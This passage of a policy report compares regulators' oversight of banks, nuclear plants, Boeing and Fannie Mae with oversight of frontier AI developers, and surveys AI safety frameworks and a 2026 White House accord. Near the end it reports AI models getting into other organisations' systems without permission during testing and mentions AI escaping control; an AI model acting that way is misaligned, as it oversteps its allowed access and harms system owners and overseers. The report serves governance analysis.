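The oil and property boom in Texas, which was about to collapse, does not seem to explain the result. Kandrac and Schlusche found nearly the same effect when they excluded the district's Texan institutions, and also when they compared only Arkansas and Missouri, neighbouring states that produced little oil. Commercial banks in the district, which had different supervisors, showed no such change. It is hard to think of a local economic cause that would have affected savings institutions but not similar banks nearby.

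Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the lost supervision led to about 24 additional failures, at a cost of $5.4 billion to the government's insurance fund. Their rough calculation combines the extra risks with the usual relationship between such risks and failure. The institutions that failed in the district also cost more relative to their size, partly because the regulator let them keep operating after they had run out of capital.

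The coverage model held each firm's chance of a serious fault fixed, but the Dallas evidence suggests that this chance rises when the regulator loses inspectors. In the example of forty firms and ten checks a year, the chance that no serious fault goes undetected falls from 21 to 16 percent if the checks are halved. If firms also became a fifth more likely to have a fault, roughly the increase in the chance of bank failure in the Dallas district, it would fall to 11 percent. The comparison is loose, since a bank can fail without having broken any rule, but it suggests that counting only the missed inspections understates the effect of losing inspectors.

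Savings institutions had a particular reason to gamble. The government insured their deposits, so their owners kept the profits if risky loans paid off, while the insurance fund covered much of the loss if the loans failed. AI developers might also gamble, because they would bear only part of the harm from a catastrophe.

### A little more attention

Few regulators lose nearly all their supervisors at once, so the effect of smaller differences in supervision also matters. Comparing closely supervised banks with others would be misleading, because supervisors spend more time on banks that are already risky. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) avoids this problem by comparing banks of similar size that rank differently within their districts. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, divides the country into twelve districts and gives extra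 attention to the largest banks in each. A bank that ranks third in its district might therefore get more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks tenth in another.

The five largest banks in a district received 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside the top five, according to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Federal Reserve's blog. Hirtle and colleagues matched such banks and found that those with more supervision had safer loans, less volatile results and smaller losses in industry downturns, without growing more slowly or earning less. The matching cannot rule out every other effect of being prominent in a region, but the result is in the same direction as the Dallas study's, even though the difference in supervision was far smaller.

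Byambaa, Hirtle and Kovner (2020) followed the two groups over time and found that the benefits appeared mainly in recessions. In good years the groups differed little, so a government that reviewed its supervisors after a long calm period could easily conclude that they were a waste of money.

How supervisors divide their time matters, as well as how much time they have. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022) used records of the hours Federal Reserve staff spent on each bank to estimate the effects of supervision and which banks supervisors prioritized. It found that supervision made banks significantly less risky. An earlier version of the study reported that larger banks take more hours, but fewer relative to their size. As a hypothetical example, if a bank twice as large took only 1.4 times as many hours, merging two equal banks would free 30 percent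 of the time supervisors had spent on them.

This is some evidence that a regulator can do a better job with fewer, larger firms. The advantage may be smaller for AI, because a bank with twice as many mortgages can use the same procedures for all of them, while a developer that trains twice as many new models may give the regulator twice as many unfamiliar systems to test.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve moved supervisors to the largest banks. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that this raised the average risk across all banks, because other banks received less attention. It may still have been the right choice, since a very large bank's failure does much more damage than a small one's. An AI regulator could make the same trade-off only if it knew that the developers it neglected could not build anything catastrophic.

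### Same bank, different supervisor

Two supervisors can reach different conclusions about the same bank. In the United States, state and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that does not depend on the bank's condition. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) uses this rotation to compare the supervisors' ratings. Since both supervisors examined the same banks under the same rules, differences in their ratings had to come largely from the supervisors themselves.

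Agarwal and colleagues found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal supervision. Banks failed more often in states whose supervisors were especially lenient compared with federal ones. The study found no sign that state officials were lenient in the hope of later jobs at banks. They seemed to be more lenient partly because they gave more weight to the local economy, which a tough rating might hurt.

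Kandrac and Schlusche describe the study as evidence that banks take advantage of the rotation by postponing corrections until the stricter supervisor arrives. They also note that it found no relationship between the number of examiners and leniency, whereas in Dallas adding staff ended the extra risk-taking. Both findings may be right, because adding people makes a large difference where there is almost no supervision but need not make a reluctant official firmer. AI developers could face a similar mix of strict and lenient supervisors if several states or countries oversee them, because some of those governments will have more to lose than others if a local company slows down.

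### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, roughly tripled in size between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

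Silicon Valley Bank was under close supervision, and its supervisors had found many of its faults. In its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), the Federal Reserve counted 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks. Some concerned its ability to cope if depositors withdrew their money quickly. In 2022 supervisors lowered its management ratings and began preparing an agreement requiring it to correct its problems. They were still preparing it when the bank collapsed about seven months later.

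The supervisors also underestimated how exposed the bank was to rising interest rates and how quickly its depositors, most of whose money was uninsured, could leave. The review also concluded that when supervisors did see problems, they did not do enough to make the bank fix them quickly. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Limited capacity may also have contributed. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 percent.

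Silicon Valley Bank had a dedicated team of supervisors, unlike the New England Compounding Center, where two regulators could each leave the follow-up to the other. The team worked through a sequence of findings, ratings and agreements designed for problems that take years to make a bank fail, but the bank lost a quarter of its deposits in a day. Inspectors of AI developers may have even less time between finding a dangerous capability and the planned release of the model. They would need the power to stop a deployment before any dispute about it is settled.

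### Are banks safer when there are fewer of them?

All of this concerns how well supervisors watch a given set of banks. Economists also disagree about whether a country is safer with a few large banks or many small ones, a dispute similar to the one over races between AI developers.

The traditional argument is that having few banks is safer. A bank with little competition earns good profits, which it would lose if it failed, so it has a reason to be careful. Competition forces it to pay depositors more, which shrinks those profits and makes taking risks more attractive. Michael Keeley used this reasoning in 1990 to explain why American banks had taken more risks as their markets opened up.

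Boyd and De Nicoló replied in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that this ignores the people who borrow from banks. When there are few banks, they can charge more for loans. A business that owes more interest keeps less of an ordinary profit, so it has more reason to choose a project that will either pay very well or fail. If the project fails, the bank loses the money it lent. In their model, adding banks lowers interest rates, so borrowers choose safer projects and banks become less likely to fail.

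Martinez-Miera and Repullo showed in 2010 that either effect can be the stronger one. Boyd and De Nicoló had assumed that a bank's loans all succeed or fail together. If only some fail, the bank covers those losses with the interest it earns on the rest, and competition reduces that interest. Adding a rival to a monopoly can then make banks safer, while adding more to a crowded market makes them more likely to fail. Correlation therefore affects this result, as it does calculations of the total risk from AI developers, but here the correlation is among one bank's borrowers.

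Evidence from different countries has not settled whether concentration makes banking crises more or less likely. In *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (2006), Beck, Demirgüç-Kunt and Levine studied 69 countries from 1980 to 1997 and found that crises were less likely where the three largest banks held a larger share of bank assets. This held when they allowed for differences in regulation, economic conditions and institutions.

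The same study found that crises were more common where rules restricted competition, such as by creating barriers to new banks. Concentration and competition can coexist, since a country can have a few large banks that compete hard. In later work, Beck and colleagues suggested that concentrated systems may be more stable because large banks tend to spread their lending more widely. That explanation does not depend on how easily officials can supervise the banks.

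Boyd, De Nicoló and Jalal found the opposite pattern in 2006, when they looked at individual banks instead of national crises. In both an American sample and an international one, banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail. Both results can be true, because a country may have several bank failures without a crisis, or a crisis in which the government rescues every bank before it formally fails.

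Later reviews give reason to avoid any strong conclusion. In *Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016), Zigraiova and Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies. The results depended on how researchers defined competition and stability, and researchers were somewhat more likely to publish some results than others. After correcting for this, Zigraiova and Havranek found little relationship between competition and stability in either direction.

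### Canada and the United States

People arguing for concentration most often compare Canada with the United States. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, while no Canadian bank did. More than 400 American banks failed between 2008 and 2012, and again no Canadian bank did. A few banks with nationwide branches have dominated Canadian banking for a century, whereas American states long prevented banks from opening branches in other states, and some allowed no branches at all.

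*Why Didn't Canada Have a Banking Crisis in 2008 (or in 1930, or 1907, or ...)?* (Bordo, Redish and Rockoff, 2015) traces the difference in stability between Canadian and American banking to nineteenth-century decisions. Canada's constitution gave the national government control of banking, which produced a few large banks and, eventually, a single strong supervisor for most of the financial system. The United States split regulation among many agencies, and risky business could move to wherever supervision was weakest.

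These causes are hard to separate with only two countries. Small American banks were fragile in 1930 largely because each depended on one town or farming area. Having fewer banks helped Canada because each bank covered more places, and merging AI developers would bring no similar benefit. Canadian mortgage lending was also more cautious before 2008. Canada's banks may also have been weaker than their record suggests. Kryzanowski and Roberts argued in 1993 that many would have been insolvent in the 1930s if they had valued their assets at market prices, and that depositors stayed calm because they expected the government to step in. Other economic historians dispute this.

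Iceland shows how badly a concentrated system can fail. Three banks held most of the country's bank assets, and all three collapsed within about a week in October 2008. Supervisors had only a few large banks to oversee, but those banks had grown to several times the size of the national economy and had taken similar risks.

### Many small failures or one large one

A banking system can survive the failure of many small banks. In 2010 the United States closed 157 of them, and insured depositors got their money back. But the failure of a systemically important bank can stop credit and payments across the economy.

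Dividing a market among more firms reduces the damage from each bank failure, but not from each catastrophic AI deployment. Suppose one bank holds all of a country's deposits and has a 2 percent chance of failing in a year. If the government splits it into ten equal banks that each have an independent 2 percent chance, the expected loss stays the same, but each failure is a tenth as large, and it is almost impossible for all ten to fail together. If ten AI developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18 percent, compared with 2 percent for a single developer. Each catastrophe is as bad as it would be with one developer, because the harm an AI model can do depends on its capabilities, not on its developer's market share.

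Splitting up a developer would reduce the danger only if the smaller companies could no longer afford to train the most capable models. Much of the case for having many banks is that no single failure will be too large, and this does not apply to frontier developers. Neither does the main reason that Canada's large banks were safer. The research on supervision applies better, because it concerns how firms behave when nobody is watching them, which does not depend on the size of a failure.

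Even among banks, size does not reliably predict which failures will spread. Silicon Valley Bank held only about 1 percent of American bank assets, but when it failed, customers of other banks with similar weaknesses began withdrawing their money too. A second bank, Signature, failed within two days. That weekend the government promised to protect every depositor at both banks, including those with balances above the insurance limit. A credible promise of money can stop a bank run by restoring confidence, but it cannot recall model weights that a developer has published.

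## Do regulators with only a few firms to watch miss less?

Silicon Valley Bank failed even though it had its own team of supervisors. Some regulators have so few firms that they can watch all of them this closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors permanently at every nuclear power plant. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees only one American maker of large airliners. From 1993 to 2008, a federal office supervised just two companies, the mortgage firms Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Serious failures happened under all three regulators despite this full coverage.

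### Inspectors at every nuclear plant

The United States had 55 operating nuclear plants with 94 reactors in January 2026, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026). The government began posting inspectors at plants on a trial basis in 1974. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating plant had a resident inspector, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each plant now has at least two, and specialists from regional offices also visit.

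*Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) puts the standard inspection programme for a plant with two reactors at 2,012 hours a year, about what one person works in a full-time job.

King, the NRC's most senior staff official, also reports that safety has improved. The yearly number of accident precursors (events or equipment faults that could have led to a serious accident) fell by about 60 percent between 2000 and 2024. Emergency shutdowns since 2020 have been about half as frequent as in the first five years of the century.

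It is unclear how much of this the inspectors achieved. Hours in the standard programme fell by 7 percent over the same period, so extra inspection cannot be the reason. King credits better equipment and maintenance, among other things.

The absence of another meltdown is also weak evidence. American plants have run for roughly 4,700 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another core melt. At the worldwide rate that Rose and Sweeting estimated, one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would be about 28 percent.

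### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining, not designed to hold pressure, still kept the cooling water in. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC later estimated that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid gave way.

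The corrosion had continued for at least four years with inspectors on site, and they had seen signs of it. Unexplained leakage of cooling water rose to 2.5 to 4 times its earlier rate but stayed well below the legal limit. Staff had seldom needed to clean the plant's air coolers before 1998, but then had to clear boric acid from them 28 times in less than three years. Filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times. In 2000 a company official reportedly showed a resident inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not remember the photographs, but told GAO they would not have seemed important at the time.

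GAO found that the inspectors did not know what these signs meant, so they did not fully report them to colleagues who might have known. Coverage was complete, but the detection rate for this fault was close to zero. Daily inspections did not help because the inspectors all lacked the same knowledge. Repeated inquiries failed to expose Madoff for much the same reason.

The NRC was also short of experts. The regional office was concentrating on plants with known problems, and the post of senior engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of a year and later for another eight months. The NRC considered the owner, FirstEnergy, a good performer, so it made fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. From 2000 until the discovery, the plant received only the best safety ratings. The NRC still rates most reactors highly, and put 90 of 95 in the top category in its assessments for 2025, according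 to Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026).

The NRC had one more chance to find the hole sooner. In August 2001, after cracks appeared in tubes at another plant, it asked the owners of vulnerable reactors to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or justify a delay. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reports that the company warned of high costs and possible power shortages in Ohio. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down but agreed to let it run until mid-February.

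The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the U.S. Congress* (2003) concluded that the NRC allowed the delay in large part to spare the company money. It also found that staff were reluctant to act without absolute proof. Meserve, the NRC's chairman, rejected both findings on the Commission's behalf in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). The agency's experts had agreed unanimously that a short delay was safe, and the cracks were within the range they had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the hole, so Meserve called judging the decision by it "Monday-morning quarterbacking."

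That last point is fair, but another criticism does not depend on hindsight. GAO found that the NRC's own risk estimate already exceeded the level the agency generally accepted, and GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low.

### Boeing's own certifiers

The FAA must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor.

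American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who check parts of the design for the agency while the company pays them. Roughly 1,500 people at Boeing did this work. The FAA office that oversaw them had 47 employees, according to World of Aviation. The agency could not easily have taken the work back. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation across the industry would require about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion.

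In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's arrangements also did not ensure that the employees doing the FAA's work were independent enough. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39 percent of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

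A report by the Democratic staff of a House committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety. According to the passage quoted by Good Morning America, this was partly to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. The training could have cost Boeing money, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator time. Boeing also felt pressure to hurry even though it had only one large rival, because it was trying to catch up with that rival, Airbus.

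Delegation alone does not explain the crashes, because the FAA had delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation is more dangerous when a design contains something the regulator does not understand, because the regulator cannot tell which parts to check itself. The inspector general found that the FAA's guidance did not deal adequately with new technology in existing aircraft models. An AI regulator would often have to oversee systems containing something it does not understand.

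Nuclear regulation also depends on the industry's knowledge, though less heavily. Of the 55 plants, 54 based their cybersecurity plans on an NRC-approved template from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the NRC had 24 inspectors qualified to check how plants carried out these plans, and eight had less than a year's experience. A shared template makes plants easier to compare, but a gap in it could leave nearly all of them exposed to the same attack.

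The crashes drew far more attention to the FAA's oversight of Boeing, but problems continued. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. Later that year, the Department of Transportation OIG (2024) found that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight still limited its ability to identify and resolve problems in Boeing's factories.

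### An office with two companies

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. Congress created both companies, and investors assumed the government would rescue them, so the companies could borrow cheaply and had little need to show that they were safe. In 1992 Congress set up the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight to make sure the two stayed financially sound. By the mid-2000s it had roughly 200 employees, about a hundred for each company.

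The office had weaker powers than bank regulators. Congress had set the companies' minimum capital by law, at 2.5 percent of the assets they held and 0.45 percent of the loans they guaranteed for others. The office was supposed to add a requirement based on a simulated crisis, but did not finish that rule until 2001. It could take temporary control of a failing company but could not wind it up.

The two companies paid for the office, but it could spend only what Congress approved each year, so the companies could pressure it by lobbying Congress about the office's budget. Bank regulators did not need Congress to approve their spending.

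Fannie Mae tried to do so. In 2006 the office reported that the company's executives had used lobbyists to seek an official investigation of the office's examiners. The lobbyists also sought a clause in a spending bill that would cut the office's budget until its director was replaced. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, found that the two companies had spent $164 million on lobbying between 1999 and 2008.

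The office missed faults as well. In 2003 Freddie Mac admitted that it had misreported about $5 billion of profit, which came to light after the company changed auditors. The office then examined Fannie Mae's accounts closely and found serious violations, and Fannie Mae eventually reduced its reported past profits by $6.3 billion. With a hundred employees per company, the office could find such a fault once it knew what to look for.

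By the end of 2007, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $75 of mortgages for every dollar of capital. House prices were falling across the country, and in September 2008 the government took control of both companies. The Treasury had put in about $187 billion by 2012, though the companies have since paid back more than that.

In July 2008 the regulator still classed both companies as adequately capitalised because they met the legal minimums. More examiners would not have changed those minimums. That same month Congress replaced the regulator with a stronger agency that could wind the companies up and did not need annual budget approval, but by then the losses were unavoidable.

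### Does concentration make capture more likely?

*Regulatory capture* means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, because each firm has far more at stake than any one member of the public.

Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups should be better at lobbying. Suppose a $5 million campaign has a 20 percent chance of defeating a rule that would cost an industry $100 million. The campaign is worth $20 million to the industry as a whole. With two equal firms, it is worth $10 million to each, so either would pay for it alone. With forty, it is worth only $500,000 to each, and every firm would prefer that the others paid.

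Real industries do not always follow this logic, partly because large groups of firms can form trade associations. Jan Potters and Randolph Sloof reviewed the statistical studies in 1996 and found no consistent relationship between an industry's concentration and its political influence.

Bo Cowgill, Andrea Prat and Tommaso Valletti later followed American companies through mergers from 1999 to 2017 and found that lobbying spending rose afterwards and stayed higher. Following companies through mergers gives better evidence than comparing different industries, but spending more on lobbying does not always bring more influence. The finding is also relevant to proposals to merge AI projects.

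Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argued in 2013 that scholars diagnose capture too easily. They wanted evidence that a policy harmed the public, and that the industry had sought it and brought it about. Fannie Mae comes closest to meeting this standard, because investigators documented what its lobbyists were trying to do. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) also blames capture, but one party's staff wrote it, and much of what it describes could have happened because the FAA had too few people and did not understand the software. The Davis-Besse evidence is weaker still, because the NRC's reasons for allowing the delay are disputed.

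Politicians can also weaken a regulator for their own reasons. A bipartisan 2024 law required the NRC to become more efficient, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reduce unnecessary burdens. In March 2026 the commissioners voted to scale back the inspection programme. Together with other changes, this cuts standard inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). A plant with two reactors would get about 1,250 hours a year instead of 2,012. Every plant keeps two resident inspectors, so coverage is still complete.

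The NRC mainly argues that plants have become safer and that some inspections find very little, which may justify part of the cut. But King also recommended spending less time on checks for boric acid corrosion, the problem the NRC missed at Davis-Besse. The agency also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, according to GAO's *Nuclear Power*. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the NRC to justify its wider reforms and questioned whether it had properly assessed their combined effect on safety. As with bank supervision, several good years would not show that the cuts were safe.

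### Firms that nobody can replace

As the heparin case showed, a regulator cannot easily stop a supplier that customers are unable to replace. If one of ten equal firms closes, the others have to replace a tenth of the supply, but if one of two closes, the other has to double its output.

The NRC kept Davis-Besse shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $640 million. More than half of that went to buying electricity from other power plants. Because those plants had electricity to sell, the public did not have to give up power for safety.

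The FAA was slow to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2018, after the first crash, the agency estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came three months later. Most other major countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The FAA then kept it grounded for 20 months, which airlines could endure because they had other planes. Closing Boeing was never realistic, since it was the only American maker of large airliners and a major military supplier.

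Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were even harder to restrain. After the accounting scandals, their regulator made them hold 30 percent more capital than the legal minimum and limited how many mortgages they could own. In early 2008, when the two companies were least able to bear more risk, it reduced the extra capital requirement and removed the limit on mortgages, because other lenders were retreating and the housing market needed the companies to buy more loans.

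Powers short of closure can reduce this problem. The FAA could ground one aircraft model without closing its maker, and the government could replace the managers of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while the companies continued to buy mortgages. If a new AI model's weights were not public, a regulator might order its developer to withdraw it and return customers to the previous one. That would be much easier in the first weeks after release, before customers came to depend on the new model.

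### What full coverage buys

Having few firms to watch helps a regulator. Its staff can get to know each firm, notice changes and respond quickly when something goes wrong. Since 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspected cybersecurity at every plant twice and found hundreds of deficiencies, most of which it would have missed if it had visited only a few plants each year. Firms in a small industry may also watch one another. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies set up their own inspection body because they expected another accident at any plant to threaten them all.

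The value of inspecting every firm depends on what inspectors can detect. In the earlier example of five firms, all inspected, the chance that no firm deploys a dangerous system was 97.5 percent when inspectors caught 90 percent of dangerous systems. That chance falls to 88 percent if they catch half, and to 79 percent if they catch 10 percent, barely above the 77 percent with no regulator. Inspecting every firm may add almost nothing when the fault is unfamiliar, as it was at Davis-Besse. Better detection also would not have made up for the weak powers of the office that supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

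These three cases show that watching every firm closely is not sufficient. They cannot show whether regulators with few firms miss more or less than others, because all three are well known for having gone wrong, and a fault that a resident inspector catches early rarely makes the news. Industries with few firms also tend to be unusually complex, which makes faults harder to find however many firms there are. The studies of bank supervisors compared similar firms, so they are better evidence that closer attention reduces risk.

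## How many AI developers are there now, and which of them does any outside check reach?

In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the strongest AI models available to the public. Perhaps ten other companies could reach that level within a year or so. The number of frontier developers therefore depends on how far behind the leaders a company can be and still count.

One way to count AI developers is to count the companies that have published a safety framework, which sets out how a company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about those risks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve such companies as of December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). GovAI had counted thirteen in October because it included Shanghai AI Lab. Twenty companies had promised to write frameworks at or after a summit in Seoul in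 2024, so at least eight had yet to publish theirs.

| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Makers of the strongest public models, December 2026 | 3 |
| Signatories of the White House accord on AI safety, September 2026 | 6 |
| Companies graded by the Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | 9 |
| Companies with a published safety framework, December 2025 | 12 |
| Developers whose models Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, tracked in 2025 | 15 |
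| Companies that had joined the Seoul commitments, December 2025 | 20 |

The longer lists add weaker companies but also leave out some strong ones. METR's list of twelve includes Cohere of Canada, G42 of the United Arab Emirates, Naver of South Korea and Magic, a small American company, none of which is among the leaders. It omits Mistral of France and four strong Chinese developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

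It is harder to count the companies that legal thresholds cover. Kumar and Manning counted and forecast models above the European and Californian thresholds, and many of those models will come from the same few developers. Developers also rarely disclose how much computing power they used, so there is no reliable public list of the companies above either threshold.

### How long the followers take to catch up

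A company that trails the leaders can still deploy something dangerous, only later. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, estimates that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale, whose developers keep the weights private. It puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The research group Epoch AI looked only at hacking skills and found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

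The longer gap in hacking suggests that general test scores may understate how far open models trail in some dangerous skills. Raschka's comparison also leaves out models that the leading developers have built but not released, so open models trail the best existing models by longer than it shows. Even so, if a closed model could help build a biological weapon, governments might have well under a year before anyone could download a model with the same ability.

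Using a model of a given ability also gets cheaper quickly. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two. Because this is the cost of running a model, not training one, its fall adds many more deployers than developers.

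A thief who copies a leading developer's weights gets its newest model without any delay. According to METR, eleven of the twelve frameworks include measures to protect weights.

Even a few developers can lead to many deployers when their models can be downloaded. Suppose 10,000 people run a downloaded model that is dangerous once they remove its safeguards, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with it in a year. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe that year is about 9.5 percent. A developer with a 2 percent chance is 2,000 times as likely to cause one as any single person in the group, but the group as a whole is nearly five times as likely to as the developer.

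### How much developers differ in their precautions

The Future of Life Institute gave its lowest grades for preparing for catastrophes. No company did better than D+ in that category, and six of the nine failed. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had not published a full safety framework.

The published frameworks also vary in how much they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods. Every company scored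 below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept.

These scores measure written commitments, and companies may do more or less than they commit to. Good grades have not prevented accidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission during testing. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Open companies earn better grades and also reveal more accidents, so a lack of reported incidents at other companies is not reassuring.

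### Clauses that tie safeguards to a rival's

Differences between developers matter more if careful developers may copy careless ones. GovAI found in October 2025 that at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) compared their models' risks with those of other available models or suggested that they might.

OpenAI's clause was the most detailed. If a rival released a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could reduce its own. It would first have to confirm the rival's release rigorously and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic could make a similar reduction on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk would be small, and it promised to press the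 American government for regulation. Google DeepMind could relax its protection of a model's weights if public models with weaker security were about as capable. Open models are only months behind, so that condition could be met soon after a release.

Under Meta's definition, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur without that model. Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would be critical.

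GovAI examined when a company could weaken its safeguards without raising the total risk. For misuse, this would require that attackers know which rival model is less protected, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. GovAI considered the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. The argument fits loss of control less well, because an AI escaping from one company does not make another company's AI less likely to escape.

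The earlier invented example had five careful developers, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a sixth with a 5 percent chance. If attackers would always choose the sixth company's model and nothing else could go wrong, the other five could relax their precautions somewhat without changing the total risk. If the six chances are independent, one careful developer that lets its risk rise to 4 percent adds less than three percentage points to the total, which it might consider small. If all five do so, the total rises from 9.7 to 22.5 percent, even though each is still more careful than the sixth.

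A company would also struggle to establish that it had met the conditions. It cannot see all of a rival's safeguards, and even its own model's abilities are hard to measure. Competition also gives it a motive to judge the rival harshly. OpenAI's promise to announce any change would at least let outsiders dispute the judgement.

Companies have since changed some of these policies, mostly to promise less. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Some made a pause depend on what competitors did.

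### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general). The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

Mascellino describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including any risk that they help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. A separate internal team should check that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

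If companies followed it, the accord would fill some gaps. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the twelve frameworks made no provision for internal audit. The accord also covers training, which most laws do not. But it creates no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". An auditor that the company picks and pays may hesitate to report bad news, as auditors did in Gujarat, and the accord doesn't require a company to delay a release while it corrects a fault. It also sets no limit on speed, which is why it has so little effect on the race in Gan's model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", according to Basu.

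### Testing by the American government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the American government. It made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Meta was still negotiating in late June, according to Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026).

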